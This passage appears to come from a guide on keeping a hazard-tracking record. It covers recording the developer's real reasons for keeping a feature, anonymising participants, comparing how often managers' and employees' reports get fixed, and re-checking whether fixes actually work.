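The reason column is useful only if the developer records its real reasons. "Customers who bring in a third of our revenue use them" may disappoint the two employees, but they can see from it that the developer understood the hazard and kept the feature for money. If the entry were "Out of scope", they would have to guess why the developer kept it. The developer should also note whether it had already planned a change or made it because a customer's lawyers complained, so that it doesn't credit the employees with a decision they had no part in.

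The owner should have the authority to change the product, which a researcher who ran the sessions may not have. If only the customer can act, the developer should record who at the customer received the warning and how they replied. The record should give participants' roles instead of their names, and the developer may have to remove other identifying details before sharing it.

Once the record has enough rows, the developer can compare what happened to hazards reported by different groups. Suppose it fixed nine of 12 hazards that managers reported and two of 12 that employees reported. The employees' hazards might have been less serious or harder to fix, which the recorded reasons and severity ratings would help to show. If they were neither, the developer has been acting on employees' reports mainly when the customer agrees.

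The test in the last few columns matters because a developer can release a fix that doesn't work. Employees may be too busy to check their tasks within five days, or may worry that corrections will annoy the manager. If the error rate in signed notes is still 0.9 in September, the fix has not made employees safer, and the developer should reopen the row.
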